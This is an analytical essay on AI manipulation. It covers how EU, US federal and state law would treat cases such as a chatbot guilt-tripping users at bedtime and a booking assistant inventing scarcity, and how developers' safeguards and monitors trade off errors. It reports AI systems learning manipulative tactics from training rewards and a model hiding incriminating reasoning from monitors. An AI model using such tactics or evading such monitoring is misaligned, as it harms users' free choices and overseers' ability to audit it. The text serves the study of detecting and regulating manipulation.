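Calling the weak assistant manipulative would be a false alarm. But a flag that means only "suspect" is useful, because tests of the assistant's behaviour will show no manipulation and the site may still rely on those results after an upgrade. The flag gives the site a reason to repeat the tests whenever it adds data or replaces the model. The site could also change the reward now, before the assistant learns to manipulate, so that it counts only switches that lower the user's bill. That would remove the reward for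 pushing people into worse deals, though a false deadline could still earn a reward if the new deal was cheaper.

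## How present law would decide the cases

The price-comparison site whose assistant never learned to lie probably would not break the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans some manipulative AI systems based on how they influence people and what harm follows, and it doesn't mention what their training rewarded. The two relevant prohibitions, Article 5(1)(a) and (b), have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaches them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

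### The conditions in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these are true:

- Somebody has placed the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take one they would not otherwise have taken.
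- The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition can be met by either an aim or an effect. The effect is a decision that the person would have made differently if properly informed, which is close to the effect criterion's choice measure. The fourth condition adds a welfare test, which applies even when the aim is beyond doubt.

The hotel-booking assistant met all three criteria, but the buyer lost only €40, which is hard to call significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected as factors to consider, and require the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. They also recommend reading the prohibitions narrowly, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

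Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. It applies if the system exploits that vulnerability and, again, has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require a particular technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission excludes loneliness from the vulnerabilities covered, since anybody can be lonely, so a lonely adult with a companion chatbot would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

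The Commission first issued its guidelines in February 2025, and the final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines are non-binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), so a court could read the article differently.

### Techniques that nobody designed

The European Commission reads "purposefully" loosely, to cover techniques that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Nobody has to intend harm, even though the word seems to require intent. The prohibition also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so the technique doesn't have to be covert.

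On this reading, the prohibition also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. According to the Commission, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them (the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this), or because the techniques earn better ratings in training on human feedback. The lease case illustrates the first, and the therapy chatbot that told Pedro to take methamphetamine resembles the second. The objective can belong to the provider that supplies the system, the deployer that uses it, or the system itself.

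But the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Similarly, a chatbot that incidentally makes false statements may fall outside the ban, especially if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

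The guidelines give no test for telling a learned technique from an incidental one, and the chatbot's line about flats going within hours could be either. The chatbot learned the line from letting agents' web pages, but produced it without any tendency to push this particular man into signing. The most workable test is probably how regularly the chatbot uses such lines and what the provider did to prevent them, which is close to asking whether the provider was negligent.

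A defendant could also challenge the Commission's reading. The word "purposefully" is in the Act itself, and a habit with no aim behind it isn't purposeful in the ordinary sense. This argument defends the companion chatbot's guilt-tripping better than it defends the lease line, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, which includes false or misleading information that merely has the *effect* of deceiving people. The claim that a good flat will be gone by tomorrow fits that category easily, while "I'll be so lonely without you" fits only if a chatbot's claim to be lonely counts as false information.

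The Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a developer can give its model a secret goal in the laboratory and count how often the model uses guilt. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so an app that tries out random, alarming reminders on its customers couldn't defend the reminders as research.

### Persuasion and consent

Article 5(1)(a) does not prohibit lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as influence with transparent objectives that gives people accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

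Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable. The Commission gives the example of a system that uses such techniques to help people learn a language faster, which is not manipulative if the system is transparent and users freely agree. Similarly, the runner's request for a push makes it acceptable to remind her of her own reasons. Her request does less to justify the lie about Maya, because she neither knew about it nor agreed to it.

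The lie would probably still be lawful under Article 5, because running for half an hour is unlikely to do her significant harm. The Commission's guidelines give a contrasting example of a well-being chatbot that encourages excessive exercise without rest or water, where some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack. The Commission considers that system prohibited even if the provider never intended the behaviour. Danger to the user, rather than dishonesty, explains the different outcomes, since the lie is the more dishonest of the two.

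The guidelines also describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. If that is allowed, the library assistant's choice of "survived" over "died" certainly is. Renzo objects to making someone believe the right thing for the wrong reason, but Article 5 prohibits this only if significant harm is also likely.

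### Readings of the six cases

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to each case as if it had happened in the European Union. Its entries are interpretations of the text and the guidelines, and an authority with more facts could rule differently on any of the cases.

| Case | Reading | Deciding element | What could change the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot's plea at bedtime | Unclear | Whether the harm is significant | One late night would be allowed; severe dependence would probably not be |
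| Library assistant's framing | Likely allowed | No harm | A reader who is choosing her own operation |
| Push to go running | Likely allowed | Consent and no significant harm | Pressure to run despite chest pains |
| Dehumidifier sale | Likely allowed | Small losses | A product that can cost buyers their savings |
| Guilt about the tram line | Likely allowed | No significant harm | Guilt that drives users to hurt themselves or others |
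| Pressure to sign the lease | Unclear | Whether the pressure is incidental and £900 is significant | Regular pressure that the provider knew about and ignored |

None of the six is likely to be prohibited as described, and the harm threshold is the main reason.

The companion case is the closest to a breach. The European Commission considers short-term, reversible effects less significant unless they occur often, and twenty minutes of lost sleep is one such effect. But if the chatbot keeps the same user up every night for months, she may become exhausted and dependent on it. The Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission says a companion that is merely designed to be appealing and makes users more engaged is allowed if serious harm or unhealthy dependency isn't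 likely. So a reward for engagement doesn't breach Article 5 by itself, but an investigator could use it as evidence that the system had the objective of keeping people online.

Small losses spread over many people are harder to classify. If the shop sells dehumidifiers to 100,000 people and 20,000 of them live in dry flats, those 20,000 lose $100 each, or $2 million in total. The Commission lists scale among the factors that make harm significant, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. Each buyer loses little, so the sales agent probably doesn't meet the test for significant harm.

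European consumer law may prohibit both the booking assistant's false line and the sales agent's claim about misted windows, although Article 5 of the AI Act does not. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the Commission uses as a guide to "material distortion", does not require significant harm. It prohibits a misleading or aggressive practice that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision he or she would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading under the directive if its presentation distorts the decision.

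In the tram case, no decision changed, but the Commission holds that effects need not have occurred if there is sufficient indication that they are likely, as they might be with other users. The case fails on harm, because someone who changes his mind about a tram line isn't significantly harmed. The resident might also claim the Act's exemption for deployers who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. He earns nothing from the chatbot, but a secret campaign aimed at a whole town is hardly personal. The exemption wouldn't protect the company that supplied the system.

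### Deception in United States consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled.

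Intent still has a minor role as evidence. If a seller meant to make an implied claim, the FTC will infer that the claim was material, presumably because sellers don't usually imply things that make no difference to buyers.

The statement also treats harm differently from Article 5. Under it, consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, so a material claim counts as likely to injure them. The booking assistant's "only two rooms left" is therefore a straightforward case of deception whether the buyer lost €40 or €4,000, and would be even if the assistant had copied the sentence from travel sites without any plan.

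The dehumidifier sale is only slightly harder to decide. The agent's claim about misted windows was poorly grounded and likely to affect the buyer's decision. She happened to benefit, but that wouldn't make the claim less likely to mislead other customers. The statement about the lease is also false and material, but a free chatbot's developer could argue that an answer generated for one user isn't a representation by the company in the way an advertisement is.

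Guilt is a harder case, because "Already? I'll be so lonely without you" is mostly a plea. The FTC could argue that it falsely implies that the chatbot has feelings. It could also use its separate power over unfair practices, but that requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, which is a harm threshold much like the European one. Consumer law is unlikely to reach the library or the resident with the tram chatbot, because they aren't selling anything.

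### Companion chatbot laws

Several American states have passed laws about companion chatbots. The best known, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), mostly requires disclosures and safety measures. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. Every operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referrals to crisis services. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

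None of these duties would help the woman who stayed up late. She is an adult, knows that her companion is a chatbot, and never mentioned suicide. The law lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if a breach of one of its duties injured them. It doesn't cover the booking assistant or the sales agent, because its definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operations.

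An earlier version of the bill would have covered the bedtime case. *SB 243*, a California Assembly committee's analysis of that version, describes a duty to take reasonable steps against giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", as a slot machine does, and against "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A chatbot that pleads with a departing user to stay plainly encourages usage.

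The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) still restricted engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally in its version of 3 July 2025, but the restriction was gone by 4 September. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the September version, records that the Assembly's amendments significantly narrowed the bill's requirements and dropped third-party audits. It also reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the clause restricted speech and that it wasn't clear that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting all users, including adults. The analysis doesn't connect this objection to the deletion.

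Even the deleted clause did not quite ban incentives to manipulate. The "rewards" it covered were things that a chatbot gives its users, such as a surprise gift or a new feature, not the reward used to train it. A developer could still have trained its chatbot for engagement if the finished product didn't encourage people to use it more. That would have been difficult in practice, so the clause would have indirectly pressured developers to change the training reward.

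Washington and Oregon have since gone further than California. Their laws, HB 2225 and SB 1546, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes both as extending regulation into engagement optimisation and design. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. This requirement applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed at minors. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with California's law won't be enough, because that law has no equivalent prohibition.

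If the companion's user were fifteen and lived in Washington, the guilt-laden goodbye might therefore breach the law without proof that she lost sleep or that the chatbot's goal was to make her stay. The rule mainly concerns what the technique does in the conversation. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, is closer to California's. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises it as requiring disclosures and protocols for users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

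### Whose intention should count

Some legal rules do depend on purpose, including the "objective" half of Article 5. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under such rules without deciding whether it has a mind. They point out that the law has never treated intent as simply what a person was thinking. In the 1954 case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no minds, and American statutes recognise contracts that automated systems make without human supervision.

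On this view, intent is something courts assign for a purpose, so an AI system's conduct could count as intentional in a negligence case but not in a criminal one. Responsibility would always fall on the people and companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay think this would stop any of them from using the system's autonomy as an excuse.

They propose five factors for deciding when to attribute intent:

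- autonomy, such as choosing means without real-time human control;
- persistence towards a goal when obstacles arise;
- a design that leads people to rely on the system;
- opacity, when even the developer cannot explain the behaviour;
- a sensitive setting or vulnerable users.

A companion chatbot that uses guilt purely out of habit could satisfy four of these factors. It chooses its own words, it invites emotional reliance, nobody can fully explain its replies, and many of its users may be vulnerable. Only persistence depends on whether the chatbot would change its method if guilt stopped working. The other factors are reasons to hold someone responsible, but they are little evidence of whether the system was aiming at anything. Gervais and Nay accept this, saying that the factors justify attribution but do not establish intent "metaphysically". A court could therefore find legal intent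 even though the chatbot does not meet the intent criterion.

Gervais and Nay also report that AI agents facing mounting obstacles kept to their objective in all fifty trials of an experiment. This is evidence that agents persist when given an explicit task, but it is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that was rewarded for engagement in training and never told to keep people talking.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposite view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which Gervais and Nay quote. They compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. The law can then hold the companies behind those programs to an objective standard, usually reasonable behaviour, and judge them by what they should have foreseen and prevented. Similarly, the keeper of a dog known to be dangerous can already be liable for a bite without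 proof of what the dog intended.

Gervais and Nay also rely on the designer's intention when they discuss a chatbot programmed to maximise session time. They write that if it succeeds by exploiting emotional vulnerabilities, the resulting harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". This argument would bring the incentive criterion into law through the developer's choice of reward. But a developer who chooses engagement as the goal hasn't thereby chosen guilt as the means, any more than a manager who sets a sales target has chosen fraud. The argument is much stronger against a developer who knows the chatbot uses guilt and keeps the reward.

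Foreseeability avoids most of these difficulties, and the main lawsuit that Gervais and Nay discuss relied on it. *Garcia v. Character.AI* concerns a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot. The plaintiff claimed that the company had designed and released a product that lacked adequate safeguards and foreseeably endangered vulnerable users. In an early ruling that decided only that the case could go on, the court focused on design and foreseeable dependence, and didn't need to find that the chatbot intended anything.

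Attributing intention to a chatbot is more useful when a rule requires a purpose that no person had. In the tram case, the resident can say that he never asked the chatbot to use guilt, and the developer can say that its model was following his instruction. The rule would still apply if a court treated the chatbot's choice as intentional and held the resident responsible for it. Alternatively, the law could hold operators responsible for any method they could have foreseen when they gave a chatbot a secret goal. A court could apply that rule without deciding what the chatbot intended.

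## Which misclassifications matter most for safeguards

A developer's safeguard applies the same rule to millions of conversations, most of which nobody will read, whereas a court decides one case at a time, after something has gone wrong. Any criterion for manipulation will misclassify some conversations, so the developer has to choose which mistakes it would rather make.

### The eight combinations

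The table covers every combination of the three criteria. It measures effect by choice or welfare, counts an incentive whenever reward or profit depends on changing the person, and counts any aim to influence as intent. Stricter versions of these criteria would change how some cases are classified.

| Criteria met | Case | Mistake | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Hotel assistant's "only two rooms left" | None | Means: only two rooms really are left |
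| Effect, incentive | Companion chatbot's guilt at bedtime | Intent criterion misses it | Adaptation: the chatbot switches method when guilt stops working |
| Effect, intent | Chatbot with a secret instruction to talk users into bad investments | Incentive criterion misses it | Consent: users asked to practise resisting a bad pitch |
| Effect only | Pressure to sign the lease | Disputed | Adaptation: the chatbot tries another line if he hesitates |
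| Incentive, intent | Requested push to go running | Incentive and intent criteria raise a false alarm | Consent: she never asked |
| Incentive, intent | Dehumidifier sold to someone with a damp flat | Disputed | Other buyers: the agent asks about damp and turns away people in dry flats |
| Incentive only | Price-comparison assistant that never learned to lie | Incentive criterion raises a false alarm | Adaptation: with more data, it learns the false deadline |
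| Intent only | Library assistant's framing | Disputed | Means: it describes both trials in the same terms |
| Intent only | Guilt about the tram line | Effect criterion misses a small wrong | Means: it argues honestly and says whom it speaks for |
| None | Flat-fee hotel assistant that reports forty free rooms | None | Means: it invents a shortage |

There are ten rows because two combinations contain two cases each. The runner's push and the dehumidifier sale both meet the incentive and intent criteria without leaving the person worse off. The push is acceptable and the sale is open to dispute, but a rule based only on the three yes-or-no answers can't treat them differently. It would also have to take into account that the runner asked for the push, or that the sales agent would have told someone in a dry flat the same thing.

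Some of these facts are much easier to establish than others. A reviewer can often judge the means from a transcript. Consent may be in an earlier conversation, if the company has kept it. Finding out how the agent treats other buyers requires replaying the sale, and testing whether a system adapts requires a controlled experiment. A safeguard that runs on every message can therefore check the means and sometimes consent, but rarely the treatment of other buyers or whether the system adapts.

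### Ranking the mistakes

How much a mistake matters depends on how many people it affects, whether they can undo the result, how long it takes anyone to notice, and whether the same mistake happens to every user.

Even rare mistakes can affect many people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But if a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 50,000 such conversations daily. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Their categories also include people who willingly hand their decisions to the chatbot,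 so the rate isn't an estimate of manipulation.

Shifts in opinion often fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI models could move people's views on British policies. Among participants they contacted again, the average effect fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

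Actions are harder to reverse. In another of their experiments, people gave real money to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity still had the original money. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The lease and the lost night's sleep are also hard to reverse. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* lists more severe possible consequences of AI manipulation, including psychosis and self-harm.

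Users are poor at noticing manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to flatter them, favour certain brands and use three other manipulative designs. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent flagged none of the manipulative ones. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged it 4 per cent of the time and followed the chatbot's recommendation 77 per cent of the time.

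User ratings can make a missed case of manipulation look like a good conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. A company that relies on complaints and ratings might therefore count its most worrying conversations among its best.

False alarms are usually easier to notice than missed manipulation. A runner who asks for a push and gets a lecture about pressure instead knows that something is wrong. But she may not notice if the safeguard only makes the message blander, and neither will a developer that never compares messages with and without the safeguard.

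The mistakes also repeat, because a model uses the same policy for everyone. A safeguard that exempts habits does so in every conversation, whereas a human trainer who misjudges a client harms only that person. Sometimes a mistake repeats only within a small group. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to harm the 2 per cent of users who would reward it and treated the rest properly, so an average across all users would have hidden the problem.

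These measures help compare two mistakes from the table. An intent criterion fails to classify the companion chatbot as manipulative, and a broad incentive criterion blocks the runner's push.

| | Excusing the companion chatbot | Blocking the requested push |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Everyone who says goodbye, dependent users most | Everyone who asks for a push |
| Reversibility | Lost sleep is gone, and dependence is hard to undo | She can set an alarm or ask a friend |
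| Time until detection | Months or never, since users stay longer | Often the same morning |
| Repetition | Every night, and further training makes guilt more common | Every request, until the developer changes the rule |

Excusing the chatbot is the harder mistake to reverse and to detect. It is also more likely to be repeated, because the reward keeps strengthening the habit. Users who cannot get a push, by contrast, will complain or leave, which gives the developer a reason to fix the rule.

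The comparison would be closer if more depended on the push. Someone trying to stay sober might ask an assistant to be blunt with him whenever he says he wants a drink. If a safeguard blocks the blunt reply at midnight, he may have nobody else to turn to, and a relapse is hard to reverse. Tarsney's objection to AI systems that mislead people for their own good also applies here to some extent, because a safeguard that refuses a push someone has thought about and asked for replaces that person's judgement with the developer's.

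Among the other mistakes, missing the chatbot with the secret instruction can be as serious as excusing the companion, depending on how many people it talks to. Excusing the dehumidifier agent comes next, because the 100-buyer calculation showed that a pitch can please most customers and still cost them money overall. The agent would probably also fall below the AI Act's harm threshold. The lease line can cost one person more than either of these, but training by imitation doesn't amplify such lines the way a reward can. The least serious mistake is flagging the price-comparison assistant, if the flag leads only to more tests.

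### Comparing two criteria by cost

A developer can't determine from a ranking alone how many false alarms it should accept to avoid one miss. Suppose a safeguard examines 60,000 attempts to influence users, 10,000 of them harmful and 50,000 acceptable. All figures in this calculation are invented.

The effect criterion misses 4,000 of the harmful attempts, because some harm takes months to appear and some never reaches the company's records. It also flags 2,500 acceptable attempts. The incentive criterion misses only 2,000 harmful attempts, mostly cases of secret instructions or copied text that no reward explains. But it flags 15,000 acceptable ones, because tutors and coaches also earn reward by changing people.

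If a false alarm costs one unit, the total depends on how much worse a miss is:

| Criterion | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is equally bad | Cost if it is 6.25 times as bad | Cost if it is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 4,000 | 2,500 | 6,500 | 27,500 | 42,500 |
| Incentive | 2,000 | 15,000 | 17,000 | 27,500 | 35,000 |

The incentive criterion avoids 2,000 misses but adds 12,500 false alarms, or 6.25 for each miss avoided. Its errors therefore do less total harm only if a miss is more than 6.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

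Whether a miss is more than 6.25 times as bad as a false alarm depends partly on what the safeguard does after a flag. If it blocks the message, a false alarm can deprive someone of useful advice. If it adds a line of context, a false alarm may waste only a few seconds of reading, and most misses would be far more than 6.25 times as bad. Tarsney prefers adding context and proposes "defensive systems", separate AI programs that check statements for misleading content and supply relevant information, so that users can still read the original and decide for themselves.

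The calculation also assumes that one attempt in six is harmful, which is probably far too many. Suppose instead that the rate is one in 1,000, with the same 10,000 harmful attempts and 9,990,000 acceptable ones. If each criterion wrongly flags the same share of acceptable attempts as before, the effect criterion raises 499,500 false alarms and the incentive criterion raises 2,997,000. The incentive criterion would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 1,249 times as bad as a false alarm.

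This is a strong reason not to block individual messages because of an incentive. It is a weaker objection to using the incentive criterion at all, because the incentive is part of the training set-up or the business, not the message. Three million false alarms might come from forty products that share the same kinds of reward, and a developer can review forty rewards without interrupting any conversations.

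### When harm arrives before anyone can measure it

The effect criterion does badly when harm is deliberate and arrives all at once. Suppose ten organisations each use a chatbot to campaign secretly before a local referendum. Each completed campaign does 10,000 units of harm, and the vote is over by the time anyone can measure its effect. An intent criterion stops five of the campaigns but wrongly flags 20,000 acceptable conversations, many of them with users who asked to hear one side of an argument. The effect criterion wrongly flags only 2,500 conversations but stops none of the campaigns.

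The total loss is 5 × 10,000 + 20,000 = 70,000 units under the intent criterion and 10 × 10,000 + 2,500 = 102,500 units under the effect criterion. The intent criterion would still have the lower loss if using it stopped only two campaigns (100,000 units), but not if it stopped only one.

The intent criterion's advantage depends on how late outcome monitoring detects a campaign. If monitoring found every campaign halfway through and limited the damage to 5,000 units each, losses under the effect criterion would total 52,500 units, less than under the intent criterion. The effect criterion would also lead to smaller losses if a completed campaign did under 3,500 units of damage. The case for using the intent criterion is therefore strongest when the damage is large and nobody can detect it early.

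Recent evidence suggests the damage could be large. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared leading AI models with human persuaders, including competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group the persuader came from.

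The AI models also raised more real money than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21p.

These effects fade, but that is less reassuring in a campaign, where people may vote the day after the conversation. The relevant effect is then 12.9 points, not the 1.9 that remain months later. But the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants had signed up for a study. A secret campaign would struggle to hold voters' attention that long, so the experiments show what a model can do with willing listeners rather than what a typical campaign would achieve.

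The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters they had coached on how the AI argued. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A safeguard that detects only appeals to guilt and fear would miss a campaign that relied on many false or selective facts.

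Applying an intent criterion requires evidence of the model's aim, and the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of that evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and says that this makes it important to develop other ways of auditing models. Five campaigns out of ten may therefore be an optimistic estimate of what a safeguard can stop if it reads only the model's written reasoning.

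But in a secret campaign the aim also appears in the operator's instruction. The company that runs the model can read "turn users against the tram line" without interpreting the model's reasoning. This doesn't help if the operator runs the model on its own computers, or if it gives an innocent-looking instruction and supplies a one-sided set of documents.

### A criterion for each stage

A developer can use different criteria during training, before release, in use and after an incident, because the available facts and the consequences of a flag differ between these stages.

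Developers can check training incentives before anyone uses the system. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues expect a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from these incentives. Reviewers should ask what the reward would favour if some users were easy to exploit. That question might have exposed the problem with thumbs-up ratings before OpenAI's sycophancy update. If the answer is worrying, the developer can change the reward or plan extra tests.

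The review has to cover more than the stated goal. Developers often train a separate *preference model* to predict which replies people will like, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had been explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it still sometimes gave higher scores to replies with a greater potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices. Carroll and colleagues add that a company can create pressure towards manipulation by repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system and keeping the versions that earn the most, even if each version's own reward looks harmless, so the reviewer also needs to know how managers choose between versions.

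Before release, the developer can test a model for manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour can be captured reliably at this stage, whereas its effects on the public have yet to happen. *CogManip* (2026), a set of multi-turn tests for manipulation, has rules for recognising 15 strategies. The rule for false urgency is based on the reply, such as a claim that the user must act immediately. The rule for one kind of sycophancy also uses the model's private reasoning, and applies if that reasoning identifies the user's error but the reply agrees with the user anyway.

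If models reveal less in their written reasoning, one of the two rules will hold up better than the other. A tester can still recognise false urgency from the reply alone, but can't tell from it whether a model is knowingly flattering a user or has made the same mistake as the user. The Google DeepMind experiments showed that tactic tests also can't replace trials with people. Developers should also check factual accuracy to catch persuasion by false claims.

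Once people are using the system, the developer can monitor outcomes. This is the only stage at which anyone can find out that a polite, accurate-sounding assistant is leaving its users worse off. It is also the hardest stage for outsiders to study. The obstacles Carroll and colleagues list are lack of access, the long time some effects take to appear, and the difficulty of knowing how users would have changed anyway. The developer has access, but it also has a reason not to publish what it finds.

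Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell from the transcripts alone whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who gives ratings had changed. A company can learn more by asking people some weeks later whether they would make the same decision again, and by looking at refunds and cancellations. It should report the results separately for vulnerable users, because an average can hide harm to the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable.

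People's behaviour is a better measure of a safeguard than their awareness of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave some participants a monitoring program, shown as an animated dog, that warned them when it detected a manipulative reply from a chatbot. These participants followed 53.7 per cent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 per cent among those without warnings, but they did not report significantly greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. A company that surveyed only awareness would have concluded that the warnings did nothing. Warnings are still only a partial defence, since people who received them followed more than half of the manipulative recommendations.

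The intent criterion is best suited to investigations, because an investigator has few cases and can run controlled experiments that a safeguard checking every message can't. Intent also affects which fix will work. If a companion chatbot uses guilt out of habit, removing that habit may be enough. If it uses guilt because it aims to keep people talking, it may switch to curiosity or invented emergencies. Tarsney leaves intent out of his definitions, but allows that a system that intends to deceive may have deceptive effects in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. An investigator who finds such an aim therefore has reason to search for harm well beyond the incident that started the investigation.

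### Whether combining criteria multiplies false alarms

One objection to adding checks is that each one adds false alarms. In the earlier calculation, the effect criterion wrongly flagged 5 per cent of acceptable attempts and the incentive criterion wrongly flagged 30 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, a safeguard that blocks anything either criterion flags wrongly blocks 33.5 per cent of acceptable attempts, or 16,750 of the 50,000.

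The developer could instead require both criteria to agree. The effect criterion catches 60 per cent of harmful attempts and the incentive criterion 80 per cent, so together they catch 48 per cent:

| Rule for blocking | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is equally bad | Cost if it is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 4,000 | 2,500 | 6,500 | 42,500 |
| Incentive alone | 2,000 | 15,000 | 17,000 | 35,000 |
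| Either one | 800 | 16,750 | 17,550 | 24,750 |
| Both | 5,200 | 750 | 5,950 | 52,750 |

The objection is correct that blocking on either flag produces more false alarms, but the extra ones can be worth accepting. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, blocking on either flag does the least total harm of the four rules, but if they are equally bad, requiring both flags does.

A better reply is that a flag can trigger a review instead of blocking a message. Suppose the 15,000 acceptable attempts that the incentive criterion flags come from 30 products, and reviewing the reward for one product costs 100 units. Reviewing all 30 would cost 3,000 units, compared with 15,000 for blocking the messages. The runner still gets her message while someone checks whether the app earns more from completed runs or from daily visits. Blocking can wait for evidence from the messages themselves or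 from what happened to users.

Reviews and warnings both have limits as safeguards. Reviews take time, and a company under pressure to release a product may start giving approval without much thought. Research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarize found that people get used to repeated warnings and are more likely to disregard one that interrupts them in the middle of a task. A false alarm can therefore lead a user to ignore a later warning that is correct.

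The checks may also fail together, although the calculation treated their mistakes as independent. A secret campaign that uses accurate but carefully selected facts could pass the reward review because nobody trained the model for it, pass the tactic test because it uses no guilt or false urgency, and pass outcome monitoring until the vote is over. Against such a campaign, more checks of the same kinds would mostly add false alarms. The developer would do better to examine the operators' instructions and the documents they supply.
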